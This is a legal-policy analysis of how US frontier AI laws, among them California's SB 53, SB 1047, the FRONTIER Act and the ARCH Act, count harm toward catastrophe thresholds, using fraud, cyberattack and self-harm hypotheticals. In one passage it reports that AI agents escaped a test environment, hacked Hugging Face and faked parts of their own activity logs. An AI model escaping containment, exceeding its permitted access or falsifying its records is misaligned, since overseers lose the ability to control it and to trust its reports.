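# Cumulative and aggregate harm thresholds in frontier AI law

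## What a harm threshold does and what a single-incident clause leaves out

A harm threshold is the amount of actual or risked harm at which a legal duty, power, liability or immunity begins. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use harm thresholds to define catastrophe, and most set them at many deaths or very large losses from one incident. Harm from an AI model can also consist of many small harms spread over a year or across millions of users. A law that counts only single incidents leaves these out, however large their total. Cumulative and aggregate thresholds are rules for adding up these small harms.

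Companies train frontier models on vast datasets and reuse them across many applications, as Brookings explains in its account of California's law. The same model can tutor a chemistry student and write the code for a cyberattack. Because a general-purpose model could play some part in almost any human harm, a duty to assess and report "harm" with no amount attached would have no clear limit. Legislators have therefore used two tests: a size test, usually based on the computing power used in training, determines which companies the law covers, and a harm threshold determines which dangers those companies must deal with.

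California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the American model for these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It follows the motto of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since built similar frameworks.

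### California's definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The act covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things.

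The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets a minimum likelihood, but the act doesn't specify a probability, and each large developer determines for itself which capabilities could pose such a risk. "Materially contribute" is looser than "cause" because a model can be one of several contributors. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough, although journalists often shorten the threshold to 50 deaths, as Fortune (2026) did. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers stolen money, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

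The words "single incident" surely apply to deaths and injuries as well as property losses, which is how the law firm Goodwin (2025) reads them. The list of model conduct is attached to those words, so if they applied only to property losses, a death would not have to involve any of the listed conduct. A lawyer might still try to argue that they cover only property losses, because they come at the end of a long sentence, after the property figure.

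The list has three entries:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft here includes theft by false pretense, that is, fraud.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

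The definition also excludes risks that come from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, or from a combination of the model with other software in which the model made no material contribution.

### The duties that depend on it

A large frontier developer must write, publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. No frontier developer, large or small, may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report a substantial danger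 from such a risk. Only basic disclosures, such as a model's release date and intended uses, apply regardless of the danger.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Private parties other than whistleblowers cannot sue over violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Fortune reported an early dispute in February 2026, when the watchdog group the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that level of cybersecurity risk. The group did not have to show harm to make this claim. But a framework need only address catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so a company can leave fraud out of its framework and avoid making any promise about it.

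A narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits what SB 53 covers, but it also leaves local governments more room to regulate. The law bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and that bar does not cover harm outside the definition.

All of these are thresholds on risk. The developer applies them beforehand, by judging what a model might do. The duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly turns on harm that has already occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

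- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

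The developer must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that legislators had narrowed some of the categories to events that actually result in harm, in order to address opponents' concerns.

The difference between risk and realized harm mattered within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The hack apparently injured nobody, so three of the categories do not apply unless losses exceeded $1 billion. The deception category looks closer to applying, since investigators found that the agents had faked parts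 of their own activity logs. But the deception must show an increased risk of catastrophe, which is defined by the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The same incident was reportable in the European Union, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would add a conduct-based trigger but leave the threshold amounts and the single-incident clause unchanged.

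The legislature's session ended on August 31, ten days after the request. The AI and privacy bills Newsom signed in September, including those covered in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, dealt with matters such as child safety and automated employment decisions. The definition seems to have remained unchanged through 2026, since the codified version on Counsel Stack, a legal database, matches the enacted wording. Cal OES, the emergency office, has a web page about the act, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that quotes the duty to send internal-use summaries and refers readers to the bill for more.

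The act also provides no easy way to change how harm is counted. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The legislature can still amend that definition, but no official has a standing duty to consider whether it should.

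### Sixty thousand frauds

Suppose a model helps criminals commit 60,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each over one year. Victims lose $1.2 billion in total, which exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. But if each fraud counts as a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold, and the developer has no duty under the act to assess the danger, plan for it or report it.

The single-incident clause, which counts only harm arising from one incident, is one of two obstacles to counting the fraud losses. The other is that fraud is on the list of conduct only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If people run the frauds and use the model to write emails or imitate a voice, the losses stay outside the definition even if a court treats all 60,000 frauds as one incident. If an autonomous agent finds the victims and takes the money by itself, the conduct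 qualifies, and whether the losses count depends on what "a single incident" means. Deleting the single-incident clause would therefore bring in only the frauds that agents run.

The act does not define "single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that set the human toll at more than 100 people but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of fraud by one gang could plausibly have counted as one scheme. The final text kept only "incident", and a court might well infer from the deletion that the legislature meant the word narrowly.

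Every harm threshold has six parts, and changing any one of them can change whether the frauds meet it. The unit of harm is what the law counts, such as dollars or deaths. The frauds cause enormous financial losses but may cause no deaths. The amount is how many units it takes to meet the threshold. The counting window is the period over which separate harms are added together. SB 53 has no window because its threshold applies to a single incident. The grouping rule determines which harms can be added together, such as those that share a model, developer, perpetrator or root cause.

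The causal link specifies how much the model must have contributed to the harm and how to treat the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the model. Some of the criminals would have defrauded people anyway. If they account for one fraud in six, the remaining 50,000 frauds total exactly $1 billion, which doesn't meet SB 53's threshold because the law requires more than $1 billion. The last part is the legal consequence, which may be a report, a fine, damages or an order to withdraw the model. The consequence affects how careful the rest of the count has to be, since a report filed by mistake does far less harm than a withdrawal ordered by mistake.

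The table keeps the facts and the $1 billion figure fixed and changes only the way of counting.

| What the law adds together | Loss counted | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each fraud stands alone | $20,000 | No |
| All frauds in one month, at an even pace | $100 million | No |
| A year's frauds by one of three equally active gangs | $400 million | No |
| A year's frauds with the model's help | $1.2 billion | Yes |
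| The same, minus a quarter that would have happened anyway | $900 million | No |

To judge the harm before release, a developer would have to forecast how many people will misuse the model and how often they will succeed. If the judgment comes after the frauds, somebody has to find the victims, add up their losses and establish that the model played a part, which the victims themselves may never learn.

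### For and against counting one incident at a time

The first practical argument for a single-incident clause is that an explosion or a cyberattack has a date, which SB 53 requires the incident report to include, and the developer can start a 15-day clock when it finds out. The frauds have no single date. If they happen at an even pace, their total passes $1 billion about ten months into the year, but the fraud that crosses the threshold looks exactly like the one before it. The developer would probably not notice, because it sees conversations and not bank statements.

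A single-incident clause also narrows the law's scope. A widely used product reaches a fixed total of harm more easily, so a popular model could cross the threshold while doing less harm per user than an obscure one. If the law simply added up all harm, the largest developers might be permanently in breach or on notice, and officials would learn little from their reports. California's officials want to avoid such excessive reporting. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

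Legislators who want scarce expert attention focused on unprecedented events also have reason to keep everyday harms such as fraud out of a frontier AI law. Fraud is already a crime, police and banks have long experience with it, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. Society can learn from the first thousand frauds and adjust, but it may not get that chance with an engineered pathogen.

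However, the victims of the frauds lose more in total than the victims of a $1.1 billion cyberattack would. Splitting a loss among many people may make it easier to bear, but it doesn't reduce the total, and losing $20,000 would ruin plenty of households. Software is also good at repetition. A model that makes each fraud slightly cheaper to commit or more convincing does its damage across many frauds, and a single-incident clause doesn't add their losses together.

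The clause is also less clear than it seems. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and most people would call that one incident. If they had attacked 700 companies through the same software flaw, it would be much less obvious whether to count one incident or 700, and a developer near the $1 billion threshold would have a strong incentive to count 700. If the law doesn't include a rule for grouping events, a court will have to invent one. The calendar problem applies to the duty to report within 15 days. It hardly affects a framework that the developer reviews once a year, which could easily include a forecast of yearly losses.

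The objection most relevant to SB 53 is that it leaves the state collecting little evidence about harms that are already happening. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and they want California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Assembly committee's analysis listed cloned voices in financial scams among the malicious uses of frontier models. It put deepfakes among the risks that had already had real effects, and it described loss of control and widespread social harm from malicious actors as "less-established". The law's definition directs developers' assessments mainly toward the less-established dangers, which is defensible if the worst case matters most. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with aggregated information about critical safety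 incidents, but the report would not include frauds directed by people, even if there were sixty thousand of them.

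## How American bills added, dropped and restored the single-incident clause

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a bill that would have added together the damage from a series of cyberattacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, the less strict bill that followed, had a single-incident clause. New York and Illinois then adopted the clause. In June 2026 two members of Congress left it out of a draft federal bill, and seven weeks later they put it back. Comparing these texts shows what the clause excludes, and how much harm would still go uncounted if a legislature only deleted the clause.

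### Related incidents and a series of attacks

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its definition of critical harm would therefore have determined which models a company could release, whereas SB 53's definition mostly determines which risks a company has to write about.

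The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, sets out four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether these form one incident or "multiple related incidents";
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model autonomously doing what would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
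- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Only the cyberattack entry includes language on counting incidents. The committee's marked-up text suggests that an earlier version already counted "multiple related incidents" and that the committee only reworded that language.

By the end of August, when both houses had passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) no longer included the word "related". The damage had to come from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". This narrowed the kinds of help that qualified, since the June version had counted any such attack that a model caused or enabled. For autonomous crime, the June version covered only serious or violent felonies, a category that California mostly reserves for crimes such as murder, robbery and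 arson. The final version covered any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including aiding and abetting, as long as the model acted with "limited" human oversight and the result was death, great bodily injury or property loss.

Neither version specified whether damage from separate autonomous crimes could be added together. A developer could have argued that the legislature deliberately allowed incidents to be combined only for cyberattacks. The state could have answered that $500 million of damage from a model's conduct is a total, and that nothing in the entry limits it to one incident. Both arguments seem reasonable. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a popular summary, described critical harm as "$500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties", which applies the cyberattack wording to the whole definition. That simplification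 is harmless in a summary, but a court would have had to decide whether the law supported it.

SB 1047 had both a broader counting rule and heavier penalties than SB 53. Under the June version, the Attorney General could ask a court to order deletion of a model's weights or, after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a full shutdown. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. This combination may seem surprising, since a mistaken count matters more when it can lead to a shutdown. It probably arose because California's legislators made everything milder at once after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as narrower than its predecessor, with a "light-touch approach".

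### State copies and a federal omission

By mid-2026 the single-incident clause was the usual wording in the states. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, found it in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which then awaited the governor's signature. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, has the same clause and the same amounts. This agreement is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it looks, because legislators in New York and Illinois may have copied the clause from California. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the transparency provisions of their laws "substantially identical" to California's.

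The exception was the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would have replaced state rules on AI development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely followed the state laws, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it did not require the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from a "single incident".

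The sponsors' published materials do not explain the omission. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invites comments on the draft but does not discuss the definition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft only lists "catastrophic risk" among the terms the bill defines.

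The omission may have been a slip. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on all 269 pages of the draft, found several others. For example, the draft doubled the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud to $2 million but capped the special fine for AI-assisted fraud at $1 million, so using AI could have lowered the maximum fine. But Bullock found some of the draft's transparency provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. Someone copying a definition that closely is unlikely to drop a phrase from the middle by accident, so a deliberate deletion seems somewhat more likely.

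Even then, the sponsors probably did not mean to make developers plan for ordinary fraud. A separate part of the draft set heavier criminal penalties for people who commit fraud.

Omitting the clause would have had modest consequences. Large developers would have had to consider a wider range of dangers in their published frameworks, and outside auditors would have checked every six months whether they were managing those dangers adequately. But no official could have used the draft to stop a release. The draft's duty to report safety incidents did not depend on actual harm, so the change in how harm was counted would have mattered less there.

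### The FRONTIER Act puts the clause back

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill again requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", and its amounts are the same as California's.

The list of qualifying conduct is also close to California's, but the entry on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons adds cyber weapons. The help need not be expert-level, only "not publicly available". A cyberattack can therefore qualify even if people direct it, as long as a model gave such help in developing or releasing the weapon.

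The new bill also gave the federal government a power that the June draft lacked. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the single-incident clause would limit the whole federal government's response to slowly accumulating harm. If the Secretary expected autonomous agents to steal $1.2 billion through small frauds over the coming year, the Secretary could not use this power to stop them unless the frauds counted as one incident.

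The sponsors may have restored the clause because of the emergency power. Letting one official switch off a commercial product is easier to defend if the law confines that power to sudden disasters. But the summary gives no reason, and the sponsors may simply have gone back to the state wording. The two texts offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison on this question, since the same sponsors wrote both within two months. They also changed many other things between June and July, so the comparison can't show what the clause itself was meant to achieve.

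The bill relies much less on the clause for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new text, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and certain deception of a developer by its own model. Developers would have 72 hours to report. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office judged to be below its own threshold, would probably have qualified as a loss of control. A year of small frauds would not qualify, because the frauds can succeed without anyone stealing the weights or losing control of the model.

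Two other provisions affect whether anyone could count such harm later. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers, but not change how the law counts harm. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning, in the summary's words, "catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". If "catastrophic-risk" modifies everything in that phrase, a state could still require developers to report yearly fraud losses, because small frauds fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If it does not modify "incident reporting", the bill might block a state from collecting those figures, even though no federal law requires them.

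### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

Anthropic has drafted a competing bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of October 16, 2026 describing the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a blocking order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order and the developer could then challenge it.

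The account does not specify whether AEGIS would add incidents together, but this hardly matters for fraud, because the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits theft and other crimes a model commits autonomously, so even a single $2 billion fraud would apparently fall outside it unless the agent also hacked somebody or escaped its developer's control.

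CNA reported that Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The shorter list and the need for a court order are both consistent with his calling it weaker. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models" and would require developers to test their models and have them independently evaluated.

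Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the November elections. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the House Science Committee had approved another Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, 29 to 0, but the bill would create a voluntary program with no enforcement power. Disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement in the Senate on hold, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

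### What deleting the clause would change

Four examples separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the rest of the definition. The first two are versions of the 60,000 frauds that cost victims $1.2 billion in a year. In one, people direct the frauds and use a model for the writing and voice imitation. In the other, autonomous agents run the frauds from start to finish. In the third example, agents attack 300 hospitals over a year at a cost of $4 million each, which also comes to $1.2 billion. In the fourth, 60 users kill or seriously injure themselves over a year after a chatbot encourages them to.

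The table shows whether each harm would probably meet the definition. The last column uses the list of conduct in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act without the single-incident clause.

| Harm over one year | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 and FRONTIER | Clause deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that people direct | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Frauds that agents run | Probably not | Probably | Only as one incident | Probably |
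| Cyberattacks by agents | If "related" | If a "series" | Only as one incident | Probably |
| Self-harm by 60 users | Probably not | Possibly | No | Probably not |

Deleting the single-incident clause would make the biggest difference to the agents' frauds and cyberattacks. The list already covers theft by false pretense and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so these are excluded only because each event is too small. Small chemical weapons attacks would also be covered. If a model helped ten people poison six victims each, the total of 60 would exceed the threshold. It wouldn't matter that people carried out the attacks, because the weapons entry doesn't require the model to act by itself.

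Deleting the single-incident clause would do little about frauds that people direct, since theft counts only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act might cover a few of these frauds because it does not define "cyber weapon". A kit that imitates a bank's website and steals passwords might count as one, but a cloned voice on the telephone almost certainly would not. The final SB 1047 came closer to covering such frauds, since it included aiding and abetting a crime, but the model still had to act with limited human oversight. A fraud might have met that test if the criminal told a model to contact 10,000 people and then left it unsupervised, but not if the criminal approved every message.

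Self-harm is excluded for a different reason. The crimes on the current list are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and encouraging a suicide is usually a separate offense. The list also includes evading a developer's control, and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot does this when it ignores an instruction not to discuss methods of suicide. That seems a stretch, because the words more naturally describe a model that escapes monitoring or resists shutdown. SB 1047's final text might have covered such cases through its broader list of crimes, because California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. But a court would still have had to decide whether 60 separate deaths over a year amount to "mass casualties", a phrase the bill did not define and people normally use for a single disaster.

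SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity" probably wouldn't have solved these problems. Courts usually interpret the general words at the end of a list in light of the specific entries before them, which here were weapons, attacks on infrastructure and autonomous crime. A prosecutor could argue that $1.2 billion of losses is severe by any standard, but a developer would answer that fraud against individuals is a matter of consumer protection, not of "public safety and security".

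A legislature that wants to count fraud therefore has to change the list of conduct as well as the single-incident clause. SB 1047's cyberattack entry is a workable template, since it covered both attacks by a model and attacks for which the model provided precise instructions. A similar entry for theft would cover people who use a model to defraud others. It would also apply to a very large number of ordinary conversations, because a request for help with a fraudulent letter can look innocent. Developers could fairly complain that they could not tell which conversations to prevent.

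### What silence and "related" leave open

If a legislature deletes the clause without replacing it, courts must decide how to count harm. They could read the June 2026 draft as covering the total harm to which a model contributes, however many incidents are involved. A developer's opponents would support that reading by pointing out that Congress had left out two words that appear in three state laws. The developer could answer that "catastrophic risk" ordinarily means the risk of a catastrophe, and that thousands of unrelated thefts are not a catastrophe.

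Even if the total counts, the developer doesn't know how far ahead to look. If agents steal $100 million a month through a model, the expected loss is $600 million over six months, which is below the $1 billion threshold, but $2.4 billion over two years, which is far above it. If the law is silent, it is also unclear whether the count restarts at zero when the developer replaces the model. Companies now release new models every few months, so separate counts for each model might never reach the threshold even if the thefts continue without a break.

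These gaps would matter more for an emergency order than for a yearly framework. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Without the clause, officials would have to decide when a slowly growing total makes the risk impending, and a developer could plausibly argue that this happens only just before the theft that takes the total past $1 billion.

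The June version of SB 1047 used the phrase "multiple related incidents", which gives courts more guidance than a bill that doesn't address aggregation. It lets them add up the harm from a campaign, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by describing one operation as hundreds of attacks. But the bill did not define "related", and whether harm meets the threshold can depend on how a court groups the incidents. In the hospital example, suppose three customers each use agents to attack 100 hospitals, each attack causes $4 million in harm, and half of the 300 attacks use the same software flaw. Grouping by customer gives three totals of $400 million, all below the bill's $500 million threshold. Grouping by flaw gives at least one total of $600 million, which meets it, and grouping by model gives $1.2 billion.

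The final wording, "series of cyberattacks", perhaps favored grouping attacks by model, because the entry described a model conducting the series or giving instructions for it. But "series" suggests some order or common plan, which attacks by three unconnected customers would lack. Neither version set a time limit for grouping attacks, so two attacks by the same customer could have counted together even if they happened three years apart.

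## Adding up deaths and losses over twelve months

On July 24, 2026, the day after Obernolte and Trahan put the single-incident clause back into their federal bill, the Future of Life Institute published a model law that replaces the clause with a yearly count. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* sets out the text, which state legislatures can copy and adapt. The proposal, also called the ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. According to Lawfare, American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

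The ARCH Act defines catastrophic harm as harm caused by an AI model that results in any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property in total over any twelve months.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one or more models over any twelve months, as long as a single frontier developer made or controls the models. A company therefore can't restart the count by replacing its model. The definition doesn't list qualifying conduct, so deaths count whether a model acts alone, helps a poisoner or encourages a suicide.

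SB 53 relies on developers' forecasts, but under the ARCH Act a court would add up the harm afterwards, so somebody would have to prove each death. The ARCH Act also requires a stricter causal link, since a model must have "caused" the harm and not just materially contributed to it.

### What the yearly count covers

The longer window brings in fewer of the earlier examples than one might expect. The 60,000 frauds cost more than $1 billion, but the ARCH Act counts only "damage to property", whereas SB 53 also counts loss. A developer would argue that stolen money is lost, not damaged. A court might well agree, because courts have traditionally based strict liability for dangerous activities on the risk of injury and property damage, not financial loss. Porcaro (2026) concedes this in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, while supporting such liability for AI. A legislature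 that wanted to include fraud would need to add "or loss of".

The 60 users who kill or seriously injure themselves would not meet the ARCH Act's threshold either, because the Act counts deaths and serious injuries separately. They would exceed SB 53's figure of 50, which combines the two. Under the ARCH Act, a developer whose models caused 99 deaths and 499 serious injuries in a year would have no obligations.

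The attacks on 300 hospitals have the best chance of qualifying, through the entry on critical infrastructure. That entry has no numerical threshold or time window, so a court would have to decide whether 300 small disruptions add up to one significant one. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes all four kinds of harm as "measured per event or over any 12-month period". If that was the intention, the bill needs to apply the 12-month window to infrastructure as well.

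The property entry sets a time window for damage "in the aggregate" but doesn't say whether to add up damage by model or by developer. Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months while its models cause $100 million of damage a month. If the court counts each model separately, because the definition begins with harm caused by "an AI model", no model's total exceeds $400 million. If it counts by developer, the year's total is $1.2 billion. The developer would point out that the drafter wrote "one or more AI models" for deaths and left those words out for property. It's hard to think of a policy reason for the difference, so the omission looks like an oversight.

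### The hundredth death

The ARCH Act makes a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" its frontier model causes, and harm is catastrophic when it results in at least 100 deaths. The most natural reading is that once the harm has caused 100 deaths, the developer is liable for all of them, including the first 99.

This creates a cliff. If damages average $10 million per death, a developer owes nothing under the ARCH Act for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100. Both sides would spend heavily on litigating the one or two most doubtful cases, and whether the first victim's family could use the strict liability rule would depend on how many other people died. A deductible would remove the jump but treat the early victims worse. A drafter could instead phase liability in, for example by making the developer strictly liable for a share of each victim's damages that rises as the death count goes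 from 50 to 150.

Families whose cases fall below the threshold would still have other claims, since the ARCH Act preserves suits for negligence, fraud and defective products. The institute's companion bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute's summary of that bill mentions both a model that leads a child to suicide and one that helps a terrorist build a bioweapon (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A family could use the companion bill without finding 99 other families, but would have to show that the model was defective.

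Section 5(a) may undo the threshold altogether. It declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law". The common law sets no minimum number of deaths for such activities, so a company that blasts rock is liable for injuring one passer-by. A lawyer for a single victim could argue that the legislature has settled the hardest point, whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, and that common-law strict liability follows for any harm, however small. This was probably not intended, because the institute's summary describes the activity as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Adding those words to the bill would weaken the argument.

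### One victim, ninety-nine strangers

The ARCH Act lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, individually or in a class action. No single person suffers the deaths of 100 people, so a court would have to interpret this as any person whose harm forms part of the total. On that reading, one family could sue alone, but it would have to prove all 100 deaths.

If a family sues early, for example after the fortieth death, the developer can ask the court to dismiss the case, and a final judgment against the family might prevent it from suing again when the total reaches 100. The bill doesn't let a court pause such a case until more is known.

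If a later plaintiff does prove 100 deaths, other families would want to rely on that finding, and American courts sometimes allow this. But if the first plaintiff proves only 98, the next can try again because they weren't a party to that case, so a developer could win on the total several times and still lose once. The state's Attorney General, who can also sue under the ARCH Act, could establish the total more efficiently in one case, but the bill doesn't make such a finding binding in private suits.

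The Attorney General's penalties raise a similar counting problem. The bill caps them at $5 million per violation, except where critical infrastructure is involved, but doesn't define a violation. The most a developer could pay for 100 deaths is $5 million, or $50,000 a death, if the whole year's harm is one violation, and $500 million if each death is a separate violation.

### Deaths in other states

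The ARCH Act can count deaths outside the state that adopts it. It applies if at least one resident suffered the harm, if any part of the harm occurred in the state, or if people could access the model from there. The last test covers nearly every commercial chatbot. Under a literal reading, 100 deaths in other countries would meet the threshold, even if nobody in the state was hurt.

A developer would surely challenge that, since courts are reluctant to apply one state's tort law to injuries unconnected to it. A version requiring at least one resident among the victims is easier to defend. If only residents' deaths counted, a small state would have little use for the law, because a product that killed several thousand people nationwide might kill fewer than 100 of its residents. But if twenty states adopted the same text, the same 100 deaths could support penalties in each of them. A drafter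 could count deaths everywhere when defining catastrophic harm, but limit damages and penalties to deaths connected with the state.

### Large developers and shared models

A fixed total per developer is stricter for developers with more users. A developer with 1.2 billion users reaches 100 deaths if its models kill one user in 12 million. A developer with 12 million users reaches the same total only if its models kill one in 120,000, so its product can be almost a hundred times as dangerous per user without meeting the threshold. If twelve companies' models caused 99 deaths per company, 1,188 people would die and none of the companies would owe anything under the ARCH Act.

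Counting total harm regardless of how many people use a product has a reasonable defense. Victims care whether they were harmed, not how many other people used the product safely, and a company that earns money from a billion users can afford to pay for more of the harm. Strict liability also normally makes those who do more of a dangerous activity pay more. The objection is strongest at the threshold, because the smaller company escapes strict liability completely instead of paying in proportion. The bill does make it hard to avoid the threshold by splitting up a company, since it treats companies under common day-to-day management of model development as one developer.

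The ARCH Act makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. A victim can collect full damages from any one of them, and that company must then recover a fair share from the others. This is meant to settle a dispute described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), where a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized an agent and the user who gave it a task could all bear some responsibility. The bill places all the liability on the frontier developers and exempts businesses that deploy or host a model if they are independent of its developer. It also voids contracts that would make these businesses reimburse a developer.

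Joint liability is harder to apply to a yearly total than to a single disaster. Suppose company A's chatbot causes 70 deaths, and company B, another frontier developer, fine-tunes one of A's models into a product that causes 40. If A counts as having developed both, its total is 110. B's total is only 40, but B is part of the development chain for a model whose deaths helped bring A's total over the threshold. The bill could support holding B liable for nothing, for its own 40 deaths, or for all 110. The last result would be absurd, since B had nothing to do with A's chatbot and the bill excludes companies whose contribution was too remote. A drafter could settle this by first deciding whether the total is catastrophic and then applying joint liability to each death separately.

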